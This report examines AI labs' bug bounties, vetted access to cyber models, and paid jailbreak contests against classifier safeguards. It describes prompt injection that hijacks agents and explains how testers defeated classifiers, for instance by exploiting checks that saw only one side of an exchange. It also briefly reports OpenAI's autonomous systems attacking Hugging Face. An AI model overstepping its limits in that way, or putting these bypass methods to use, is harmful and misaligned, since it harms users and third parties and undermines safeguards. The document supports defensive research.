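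The checks can be quick. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher reports that, under the earlier version of the programme, Claude blocked some of their work one morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon. This speed is convenient for honest applicants but leaves little time to look into anyone's history. Anthropic can use a lighter check for Defense Access because that tier unlocks less and Anthropic can withdraw access later.

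Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Members can't pass their access on. A firm that wants to use Claude on its customers' systems needs separate approval, and under a managed service the customers may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI's partner programme has a similar rule under which approved security firms keep control of the models and their customers get no direct access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Without such rules, an impostor who failed the vetting could get access by becoming the customer of someone who had passed.

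### Contractors with deep access

Companies also hire security firms to attack their systems. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI announced an arrangement with the security firm Hacktron. EconoTimes reported that the work would assess whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services. These connections attract attackers because an agent that can read a customer's email or files has access to private data and is exposed to prompt injection.

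Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced a similar exercise with another firm, Cathedral, whose researchers would work with OpenAI's staff and use its models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. SecurityWeek reported that, under an older arrangement, the firm SpecterOps would carry out continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. EconoTimes did not report the terms of Hacktron's access, so it may be narrower than SpecterOps's.

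A contractor gets to test systems that public bounty rules usually put off limits. Someone with this access could learn where the company is weakest and sell or use that knowledge, but a company can supervise one known firm much more closely than thousands of strangers. The contractor also commits its staff and reputation to the work, and its contract can make it liable for leaks. However, a single firm has its own habits and blind spots, and it may be less willing to publish criticism because it depends on the client for future work.

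In its August announcement, OpenAI quoted the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, who said GPT-5.6-Cyber had needed less than a day for tasks that earlier models had failed to solve in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. The comment is useful first-hand evidence of what a vetted user gains, but it comes from a firm that OpenAI had hired.

### What an impostor could gain

The argument for vetting depends on what a malicious person could do with special access that they couldn't do with an ordinary account. A public bounty adds almost nothing. A private jailbreak campaign adds slightly more. Participants still have to find the jailbreak themselves, but they may learn which questions the company considers most dangerous and can make repeated attempts without being banned.

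According to OpenAI's figures, someone who moved from an ordinary account to vetted access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model, would get answers to advanced attack requests about 63 times as often. They would also not have to look for a jailbreak, or find a new one whenever OpenAI blocked the last.

This comparison probably overstates the gain for a skilled attacker. OpenAI did not describe its test as including attempts to jailbreak the ordinary model, so the 1.5% figure may be far below what a determined person could achieve. If the public model's safeguards are easy to defeat, strict vetting for the permissive model prevents little misuse. Vetting is most useful when those safeguards are strong, and strong safeguards also block more honest defenders, who then need to apply for access. This is why the companies developed safeguards and vetting together.

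Attackers can also use other models. In February, OpenAI expected that there would soon be many models with strong hacking abilities, including some that people can download and run themselves. An attacker with one of those has no need to deceive OpenAI. An impostor gains only the restricted model's lead over the best unrestricted one, which can be large when a new model comes out. Bot Mutiny reported from OpenAI's figures that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same testing setup. Part of the improvement probably came from GPT-6 Astra, the newer general model on which OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber.

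Restricting access therefore gives defenders a head start in finding and repairing flaws. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because its figures come from a survey of only some partners. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it, and if attackers get a similar model before then, they can find many of the same flaws.

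An impostor with deep access to a company's own systems, such as OpenAI's network, would learn things that no other model or account could provide. The need to choose contractors carefully therefore doesn't weaken over time, whatever competitors' models can do.

### What identity checks and logs prevent

Identity checks work best against people who need to remain anonymous. Someone who runs small frauds can usually open a new account after a ban, but this is much harder if every account requires a passport. The checks also make it possible to trace an attack to a person, which should discourage security professionals with a career to lose.

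These checks do less against an organised group with the resources to look legitimate. A state intelligence service could register a company, wait a year and hire certified testers. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide states that the company considers the risk that a member will divert the model's abilities to other uses, or that someone will force a member to hand over access. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

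Someone could also bypass the vetting by stealing an honest member's account. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a thief can't get in just by tricking someone into revealing a password. Anthropic will require a login with similar protection for Defense Access from 15 December, and already does for the higher tiers. Its limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could misuse an organisation's access from inside.

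Neither company can easily check whether a member has permission to attack a target. A genuine tester with a real passport may still attack a system without the owner's consent. Anthropic asks in-house teams seeking Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI allows work on other people's systems only with explicit authorisation, and makes users responsible for staying within the limits of that authorisation. Both companies therefore rely largely on the member's word, and on the prospect of losing access if it proves false.

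Logs help limit misuse because they record what members do after approval. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data, so that it can look for misuse and have people review warnings from its automated systems. A break-in usually takes many steps, so monitoring may catch it before the last one, but it can't undo a harmful answer that the user has already copied. Anthropic also lets organisations that are already exempt from data retention keep that exemption when they use the programme, which leaves it less to investigate afterwards. It is working on a system that would let eligible organisations store the data themselves.

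These checks do not stop a model from causing harm that its user never intended. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from both misuse and misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people want. Its own autonomous systems had just attacked Hugging Face, although it said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. It advises customers to run the models in isolated environments, define which systems the models may access and add a separate review step to block destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the later model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. These measures apply to every user, however trustworthy.

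### Who is left out

The people most likely to fail the checks are not necessarily the most dangerous. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers or for Daybreak Red, even if they have found more serious flaws than many of the firms that qualify. They could join a firm that has access, but they would lose the independence that makes their work useful. A new company with excellent testers may be ineligible because it has been registered for less than a year. Some researchers use a pseudonym because they fear legal threats, and they would have to give the AI developer their real name. Anthropic's programme also requires a paid account.

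Anthropic also considers the legal and regulatory environment in which an organisation operates, so a capable firm may be denied access because of the country it works in. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which leaves it plenty of room for judgement. Researchers in poorer countries may find it harder to show this ability if they lack a well-known employer, even though hospitals and banks in those countries also need defending.

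CISA's directive for US federal agencies rules out this kind of vetting. The agencies can be open because an outsider who reports a flaw needs only permission to look for it. OpenAI and Anthropic also supply the tool, so they have a stronger reason to check who gets access. That reason is strongest for GPT-6 Cyber and Specialized Access. It is weaker for Daybreak Blue, which raised the completion rate for advanced attack requests by only half a percentage point in OpenAI's own test. A researcher who loses access to Daybreak Blue should at least get a clear reason and a way to appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

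Vetted access does little for people who want to test AI models' own safeguards. Anthropic adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards for members of its programme, and its safeguards in areas such as biology stay fully in force. A biologist who wants to know whether Claude would help someone make a dangerous virus would need separate permission to test this, even after passing every identity check in the programme.

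## What laboratories pay for, and how much

AI companies pay far more for ordinary security flaws than for flaws in how their models behave. By November 2026, OpenAI was offering up to $172,000 for a security flaw in a product such as ChatGPT. Its public safety programme had opened in March with a top reward of $7,500, even for showing that an attacker could hijack one of its agents. Companies mostly pay for jailbreaks through private programmes, and few pay for reports of a model confidently stating something false.

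### The main programmes compared

The table covers five programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Programme | Pays for | Doesn't pay for | Top reward | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security flaws in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and other products | Jailbreaks | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone who follows the rules |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways round account bans | Jailbreaks | $7,500 (March 2026) | Anyone who follows the rules |
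| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological dangers | Models outside the current round | $25,000 (spring 2026) | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary security flaws, which go to another channel | $25,000 (2025) | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Google's main programme | Security flaws in Google's products | Jailbreaks (2025 policy) | $101,010 (set in July 2024) | The public |

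The two $25,000 rewards applied to particular rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) ran from April to June, and OpenAI has since accepted rolling applications for its later models. Anthropic offered its $25,000 in 2025, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

The figure for Google's top reward comes from *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of the company's own records. Google has separate programmes for Chrome, Android, open-source software and abuse of its products, each with its own rates. Across all of them, it paid 632 people in 68 countries in 2023. Piao and colleagues quote Google's view that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". A company that expects jailbreaks to keep appearing whatever it does has a financial reason not to offer a fixed price for each one.

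Anthropic also runs a public bounty on HackerOne for security flaws. On 7 May 2026, it stopped taking new reports through its older disclosure programme there and sent everyone to the bounty. Anthropic does not pay for physical break-ins, brute-force attacks or complaints about missing good practice that come without a working attack. It also excludes some risks that it considers the user's own choice. For example, Claude Code, its programming agent, has a mode in which it can change any file in its working folder without asking first. If other software then runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible for having switched the mode on and pays nothing for a report of the attack.

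Microsoft and Meta have both written AI-specific rules that favour flaws that appear reliably. Piao and colleagues quote Microsoft's description of one eligible type, an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Meta rejected AI reports that "cannot consistently be reproduced". OpenAI accepts a hijack that works half the time. The same unreliable attack could therefore qualify at one company and fail at another, even if it harmed both companies' users equally.

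Meta also pays less if the flaw gives only limited internal access or exposes material that Meta deliberately lets people collect automatically. Microsoft has changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to adjust how it evaluates and prices reports.

In August, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* that Microsoft had paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers. The average was about $35,600 each, although a few very large awards can raise such an average considerably. Google paid $17 million in 2025. Neither total shows how much went on AI flaws, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* covered rewards from all three companies for flaws in AI agents.

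### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that could do real harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Its safety and security teams both sort the reports and can move them between the safety and security bounties. This helps testers because outsiders find it hard to tell which bounty a problem belongs to. For example, if planted text makes an agent leak someone's email, the flaw is in the model's judgement, but the result looks like an ordinary data breach.

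The programme has three categories, and the broadest is for agents. It covers the Atlas browser, the Codex programming tool and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. Many of these connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting an agent to email, databases or file storage. OpenAI accepts reports of planted text that takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of an agent performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or any other harmful action if the tester can show the harm is plausible and material.

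Anyone testing MCP connections must also obey the terms of service of the companies whose services are connected. OpenAI can authorise attacks on its own agent but not on someone else's email service. This requirement is fair to the other companies, but it limits tests of the connections through which an attacker's text is likely to arrive.

OpenAI's second category is its own proprietary information. Testers can report model answers that reveal secrets related to the model's reasoning, or vulnerabilities that expose other confidential material. The third category is account and platform integrity, which covers ways to get round controls on automated use, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, and evade a suspension or ban. A flaw that lets users reach data or features beyond their permissions belongs in the security bounty instead.

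The immediate victim in those last two categories is OpenAI, but account integrity also matters for safety. Banning someone for trying to build malware achieves little if they can return within the hour, and vetted access depends on the same account controls. The case for treating leaked trade secrets as a safety problem is weaker.

OpenAI's rule that a hijack must work at least 50% of the time applies only to attacks with planted text, and the announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts. With few attempts, luck has a large effect. If a triager tries an attack ten times and requires five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 60% will fail about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time. More attempts would make the result fairer but take the triager longer.

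The larger problem is that an attacker can reach many victims at once. If someone plants text on a page that 10,000 people's agents read, and it takes over one agent in ten, the attacker has about 1,000 victims, yet the attack is far below OpenAI's threshold. A rule that multiplied the success rate by the number of people exposed would cover such an attack, but triagers would have to estimate the exposure, and testers would dispute their estimates. The threshold may also exclude fewer attacks than it seems to. The Next Web cites a review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, and attacks that adapted to the agent's defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

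Qualifying for a reward is easier than earning the top one. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem if the report also includes clear recommendations for dealing with it. OpenAI has discretion over every amount. Asking for recommendations is reasonable for conventional software, where a good tester can often guess what the faulty code looks like, but demanding for a model whose training and filters the tester can't see. A few days after the launch, Quinn found that OpenAI had paid an average of $500 for two reports, which are too few to show what the programme normally pays.

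OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks because of how it defines harm here. It wants a tester who gets a model to break its content rules to show also that the failure could hurt someone. This keeps out many trivial reports, but it leaves a gap between trivial jailbreaks and those serious enough for a private campaign. For instance, someone who finds a reliable way to get a model's help with fraud has no guarantee of payment unless OpenAI is running a campaign on fraud or makes an exception.

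### The security rewards of November 2026

OpenAI raised its highest security reward from $20,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in March 2025, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported. Most testers will never find a flaw that earns the maximum, and typical payments did not rise with it. When Quinn checked in the spring of 2026, the security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws, and the average payment over the previous three months was $590.95. That was less than half the average from the programme's first day in 2023, although the earlier average was based on only 14 flaws.

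Researchers could receive modest sums even for serious findings. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that the security firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let outsiders read private ChatGPT conversations. The Italian news site said that before OpenAI raised its rewards, they were rather low compared with its competitors'.

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for medium, high and critical flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the reward ranges for these flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product now earns a base bounty of up to $30,000. The base for an "exceptional" critical flaw stayed at $100,000, so anything above that comes from bonuses.

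OpenAI multiplies the base by up to three bonuses. One is for the quality of the report, above all a reliable demonstration that isolates the flaw, establishes when an attacker could use it and proves its effect. Another is for loyalty, in five tiers. The third is for flaws in priority areas such as newly launched features, and OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for these. Punto Informatico gives OpenAI's example of an exceptional flaw in a new feature, with an excellent report from a tester in the top loyalty tier:

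$100,000 × 1.30 (new feature) × 1.15 (report quality) × 1.15 (loyalty) = $171,925

The published example gives the first two multipliers and the total, which imply a loyalty multiplier of 1.15. OpenAI multiplies the bonuses, which adds $11,925 more than summing the three percentages would. If the lowest loyalty tier carries no bonus, a newcomer with the same flaw and an equally good report would get $149,500, or $115,000 if the feature were an old one.

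Each bonus rewards something that saves OpenAI money or reduces its risk. Good reports take less time to check, and regular testers already know the products and the rules. New features have had less testing, so a flaw there is more likely to have escaped notice. In an internal operation called Defense Factory, OpenAI engineers also use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes. In the announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, OpenAI invites outsiders to look for flaws that "our testing may have missed". If AI models find most of the easy flaws internally, outsiders will need more time to find each one, so higher rewards make sense.

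The increase also applied to reports that OpenAI had received but not yet rewarded, and it agreed to pay any difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Without such a rule, testers would have lost money by reporting promptly, and anyone expecting another increase would have a reason to delay reporting a flaw.

### What other AI companies accept and pay for

Piao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether OpenAI's priorities are typical. They took their 264 companies from nine lists of AI products published by the research firm Gartner, counting each company once even if it sold several products. They collected 168 disclosure documents and compared them section by section. For companies that mentioned AI flaws, they also checked archived versions of the documents to see how the rules had changed.

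The study sorted the 264 companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies (17%) explain how to report AI flaws, though some direct those reports to a channel that pays nothing. Another 115 (44%) are "silent", meaning they accept security reports but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are "restrictive", a label that can mislead because it covers companies with no policy as well as those that refuse AI reports. Most of this group seems never to have addressed the question, since 96 of the 264 companies had no reporting channel of any kind.

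Nine of the proactive companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and the travel firms Priceline and Skyscanner, gave testers particularly clear support. Travel firms may take an interest because their chatbots can change bookings and handle customers' details. Companies that build their own models were the most likely to mention AI flaws, but only 48% did.

Companies were nearly as ready to accept flaws that threatened their own property as flaws that threatened customers' data. Nine of the ten mentions of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or reconstructs how it works, were in scope. Harmful or insecure answers were in scope in only 10 of 22 cases. When companies explained why they excluded an AI flaw, eight said it had no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and only two said they couldn't patch it. In 2023 OpenAI had emphasised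 how hard models are to repair, and companies may have had this in mind when they gave other reasons.

Piao and colleagues excluded private programmes, those that refused AI flaws and those that paid nothing. That left only 33 programmes, or one company in eight, that published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty of these used the same price scale for AI flaws as for any others. Four paid less for AI flaws, perhaps because they considered them less harmful or easier to find. Nine paid more than they did for most conventional flaws of similar severity, often because they classed their AI products as core assets. But no company's top reward for an AI flaw was higher than its top reward for a conventional one.

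OpenAI's low ceiling for safety reports therefore puts it in a small minority, at least among companies that publish their prices. The comparison is imperfect, because many of the AI flaws in those 33 programmes are conventional attacks on AI products, which OpenAI would pay for under its security bounty. A company can also advertise a high price for AI flaws and then reject nearly every report. The study examined published rules up to August 2025, so it doesn't show how often or how much companies paid.

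Bounty rules for AI have been changing quickly. The first change that Piao and colleagues found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Three companies made changes in 2021 and 2022 combined, seven did in 2023, and at least 20 did in 2024. Most companies' first updates dealt with scope, and they usually addressed prices later.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly recorded incidents involving AI from companies in their sample. Most incidents concerned content, such as misinformation or discrimination, while the policies concentrated on technical attacks. This suggests that testers have the least financial reason to look for the harms people most often complain about in public. It doesn't prove that the companies chose badly, because the incident database takes submissions from journalists and users, who notice an offensive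 answer more easily than a stolen model.

### 0DIN, a bounty for other companies' models

Testers whose findings fall outside a laboratory's rules may be able to sell them to someone else. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty programme called 0DIN that pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. It covers applications including Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet browser and the programming tools Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro.

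It sets prices by what an attacker could make the application do. It pays $2,500 to $7,500 for flaws that let an attacker change or delete data without permission, such as files on a disk or content in other people's accounts. Flaws that let an attacker run unauthorised commands or code, or take actions on someone else's system, earn $5,000 to $15,000. The price doesn't depend on whether the cause was planted text or a badly designed tool, which avoids some arguments about what kind of AI flaw the tester has found.

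0DIN also covers the models themselves, including several versions of Claude, and accepts some jailbreaks that the laboratories' public programmes refuse. It excludes some findings for individual models. For Claude Fable 5, it doesn't accept jailbreaks that produce information about illegal drugs, and for Google's Gemini in Workspace, it doesn't accept prompt injection. It pays nothing for revealing the weights of BLOOM, which anyone can already download.

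For some flaws, Mozilla's 0DIN pays more than the maker does. A tester who made Atlas take an unauthorised action on another company's system could earn up to $15,000 from 0DIN, twice the top reward in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. If the same flaw counted as a security vulnerability, OpenAI might pay much more. But OpenAI's bounty requires confidentiality, so selling the details to Mozilla first could make the flaw ineligible for OpenAI's reward.

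An independent buyer such as Mozilla is useful when a laboratory doesn't accept reports about a type of flaw, and the buyer's prices give some idea of what others think the information is worth. However, Mozilla can't retrain Claude or change Copilot's code, so any repair depends on the product's maker.

### What happens when rewards rise

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in one of its bug bounty programmes from $31,337 to $101,010, which gave economists a rare chance to measure the effect of higher rewards. The new maximum applied to flaws in Google's most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. Google had hardly changed the programme's rates since 2013. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, examined 957 confirmed flaws that the programme received between January 2023 and December 2024. They compared these with 367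 flaws from two other Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

The total number of flaws rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but a statistical test found no clear jump in July 2024, so the rise alone isn't strong evidence that money was the cause. The evidence is better for the most valuable flaws. Tier 0 reports rose by three a month and did show a jump at that point, and the comparison programmes had no similar increase.

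Wang and colleagues also calculated elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google actually paid. An elasticity above 1 means the number of flaws grew by a larger percentage than the average reward.

| Type of report | Flaws per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
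| Exceptional merit | 1.50 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |

The estimate for Tier 0 flaws was 7.24, with a plausible range of 2.2 to 32, so it is safer to conclude that the response was strong than to rely on the exact figure. The range for reports of exceptional merit was also wide, from 0.36 to 5.39.

Raising rewards is expensive because the company also pays more for flaws that testers would probably have reported anyway. Google's monthly spending on rewards for severe flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, and it received 5.45 more reports of them a month. Each additional report therefore cost around $17,000, more than twice the new average reward. The same calculation for reports of exceptional merit gives a similar cost. Both calculations assume that the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reports. If they caused only part of it, each extra report cost more.

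The number of new researchers each month stayed about the same after pay rose, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Experienced researchers also found more of the Tier 0 flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant: professionals, who go where the pay is best, and people who come across a flaw while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the effort. Paying the second group more makes little difference to how many flaws they notice.

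Given Google's results, OpenAI's loyalty bonus looks less well aimed. It gives established testers a reason to stay, but some of Google's gain came from skilled newcomers, who would start at the bottom of OpenAI's five tiers. The higher base rewards should matter more to them. OpenAI's extra money for good reports has better support, since reports of exceptional merit tripled at Google. However, Google had raised its rewards generally, so the study can't isolate the effect of a quality bonus.

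Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. Google's was the only large bounty programme to raise its rewards during the period, which made it more attractive relative to its rivals. If every AI company raised its rewards together, each would probably gain less than Google did, because they would be competing for the same researchers. Higher pay could still increase the total number of researchers by persuading more people to make a career of this work, but six months is too short to see that.

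The results may also not apply to jailbreaks. Google was paying for reports of conventional security flaws, so the study can't show whether more money would bring better jailbreak reports.

The study also describes a market in which people did most of the searching for flaws. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 partly to avoid the effect of AI tools, which led to a surge in worthless reports in 2025. Abdullahi links Microsoft's record total to AI-assisted reporting and growing participation. If AI makes flaws easier to find, a company may get more reports without raising its rewards, but it will also have more to check.

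### A tester's expected pay

Someone deciding whether to look for a flaw has to consider the chance of earning nothing. Expected hourly pay is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, divided by the hours of work. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tester spends 40 hours trying to hijack an agent, for a reward of $7,500, and has a one in ten chance of success:

$7,500 × 0.10 ÷ 40 hours = $18.75 an hour

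To succeed, the tester must find a flaw, report it before anyone else, persuade the company that it is in scope and have it graded as worth the full amount. If the company paid $500 instead, the expected rate would fall to $1.25 an hour. A tester who could earn $100 an hour as a consultant would need a 53% chance of the full $7,500 to expect the same income.

The average also leaves out the risk of earning nothing, which would still be 35% after ten such attempts, or 400 hours of work. A salaried researcher or a security firm can bear that risk more easily than someone who relies on bounties for income. AI tools could raise the expected rate to $75 an hour if they cut the work to ten hours per attempt. But rival testers have the same tools, so the chance of being first would probably fall.

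Grants deal with this risk by paying for the work whether or not it turns up a flaw. They suit slow research better than a prize for a single working attack does, for example when the aim is to study why a class of prompt injections succeeds. But they are hard to get. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reported that its cybersecurity grant programme had reviewed more than a thousand applications in two years and funded 28 projects.

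## Paying people to break safeguards: the contests and what they prove

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have run contests that pay testers for universal jailbreaks on biological weapons and similar dangers. Anthropic has published detailed results, while OpenAI's announcements contain the rules but no results. In some rounds nobody found a universal jailbreak. A company can cite this as evidence that its safeguards work, but how strong that evidence is depends on who took part, how long they tried and what counted as success.

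### How the contests work

Every tester gets the same list of forbidden questions, usually five to ten. The top prize is for one method that gets detailed answers to all of them. A grader decides which answers count. Most rounds last a week to a few months.

The contests focus on universal jailbreaks because of the kind of attacker the companies fear. Anthropic worries mainly about someone without expert training who wants to make a weapon. That person would need help with many steps and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. A trick that works on one question would be of limited use to them, but a universal jailbreak would in effect give them a model without safeguards.

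A fixed list of questions lets people check whether a jailbreak is "universal". Without one, testers and the company would argue over how many successes were enough. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the first contest in August 2024. The company chose questions for it that were safe to show to hundreds of strangers, so they were partly stand-ins for what an attacker would ask.

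Anthropic needs a grader because a model can seem to comply while giving only vague or wrong information. The company first collects answers from a version of the model without safeguards. One AI system turns these into a checklist of details a useful answer would contain, and another counts how many of them appear in the answer the tester got from the model. In the first contest, an answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

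A time limit lets the company keep the safeguards unchanged while people attack them, and get the results before it releases a model. It also lets the company compare the number of successes with the total effort spent.

### Anthropic's first contest

Anthropic built its contests around a system called Constitutional Classifiers. The company writes a list of rules, the "constitution", on what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the rules allow it to explain high-school chemistry but not to help someone buy restricted chemicals. An AI model then writes many example conversations, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer.

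Anthropic received 800 applications for the first contest and invited 405 people, after Claude 3 Opus had scored most applicants for effort, skill and ethics. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They spent two months trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions, for a top reward of $15,000.

Anthropic estimated the testers' total effort from usage logs, which it calibrated against the hours some of them reported. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417, but it usually quotes the more cautious figure of over 3,000.

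Testers sent in 113 reports, of which Anthropic analysed 85. None contained passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had passing answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five passing answers, and the most successful tester reached six by combining reports. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because it rewarded partial success.

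One report at first appeared to succeed on all ten questions. Anthropic traced this to a programming error that had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, so it didn't count the report as a universal jailbreak. This is a fair way to judge the classifier, but an attacker would have benefited whichever part of the system had failed. The finding of "no universal jailbreak" applies only to the classifiers, not to the rest of the system.

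The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. A filter that blocks nearly half of all conversations will stop many attacks just because it blocks so much. The contest showed that a very strict system could withstand two months of attacks, but did not show whether a usable one could.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then retrained the classifiers on a wider range of harmless material and reset their thresholds. A version designed to block chemical weapons content raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

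From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration system with eight questions on chemical weapons. It offered no money until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

The classifiers held for the first five days of the contest. In the last two days, four individuals or teams passed all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, partly because that tester had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had promised $30,000 but rewarded all four, paying $55,000.

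The participants spent about 3,700 hours on the system and had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 participants as people who had got past the classifiers on the first question. More people therefore probably tried, and the success rate of 4 in 339 leaves out anyone who failed on that question.

Each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. They needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on the sixth question, and even after passing seven questions, they spent at least three more hours on the last one. Even the winners had to keep adapting their methods, so a universal jailbreak was less widely applicable than the name suggests.

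### The May 2025 round and the standing programme

For its next round, Anthropic (2025) invited earlier participants and new applicants to test unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000. The round ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers against biological weapons and moved the testers to a new programme on that model.

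Anthropic later published results for classifiers of this generation protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testers found four jailbreaks that got passing answers to all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. The classifiers had become practical to use, but skilled people could now defeat them in less than a working week.

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that its bounty and other tests had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it had fixes for all of them. But it had missed at least one, a simple universal jailbreak that the testing organisation FAR.AI found in a six-hour test, according to *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release.

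The standing programme has continued since then, with accepted testers getting free access to a copy of the latest model and its current classifiers. They may use it only to try to get answers to eight questions about biology. In February 2026, Anthropic reported an average of more than 100 active testers a month and a top reward of $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists a maximum of $35,000, so the amount seems to have varied over time or between campaigns.

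A standing programme suits a product that keeps changing, because a contest result applies only to the version that people attacked. Anthropic has repeatedly altered its classifiers to make them stronger and cheaper to run. Before a major change, it generally runs a dedicated bounty on the new version, and it also ran one before releasing Claude Fable 5. Even failed attacks are useful to the company because it can train on them.

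### How the classifiers changed between rounds

The two original classifiers each checked only one side of the conversation. Testers learned to exploit this, since an answer can look harmless without the question. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the prompt. This took about 50% more compute to run, so the company next put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total.

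In the latest version, the first check is a "probe", a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model produces these numbers anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

Anthropic tested four designs with paid testers. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions, and as universal if it got passing answers to all eight.

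| Design and protected model | Test queries | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Relative running cost | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
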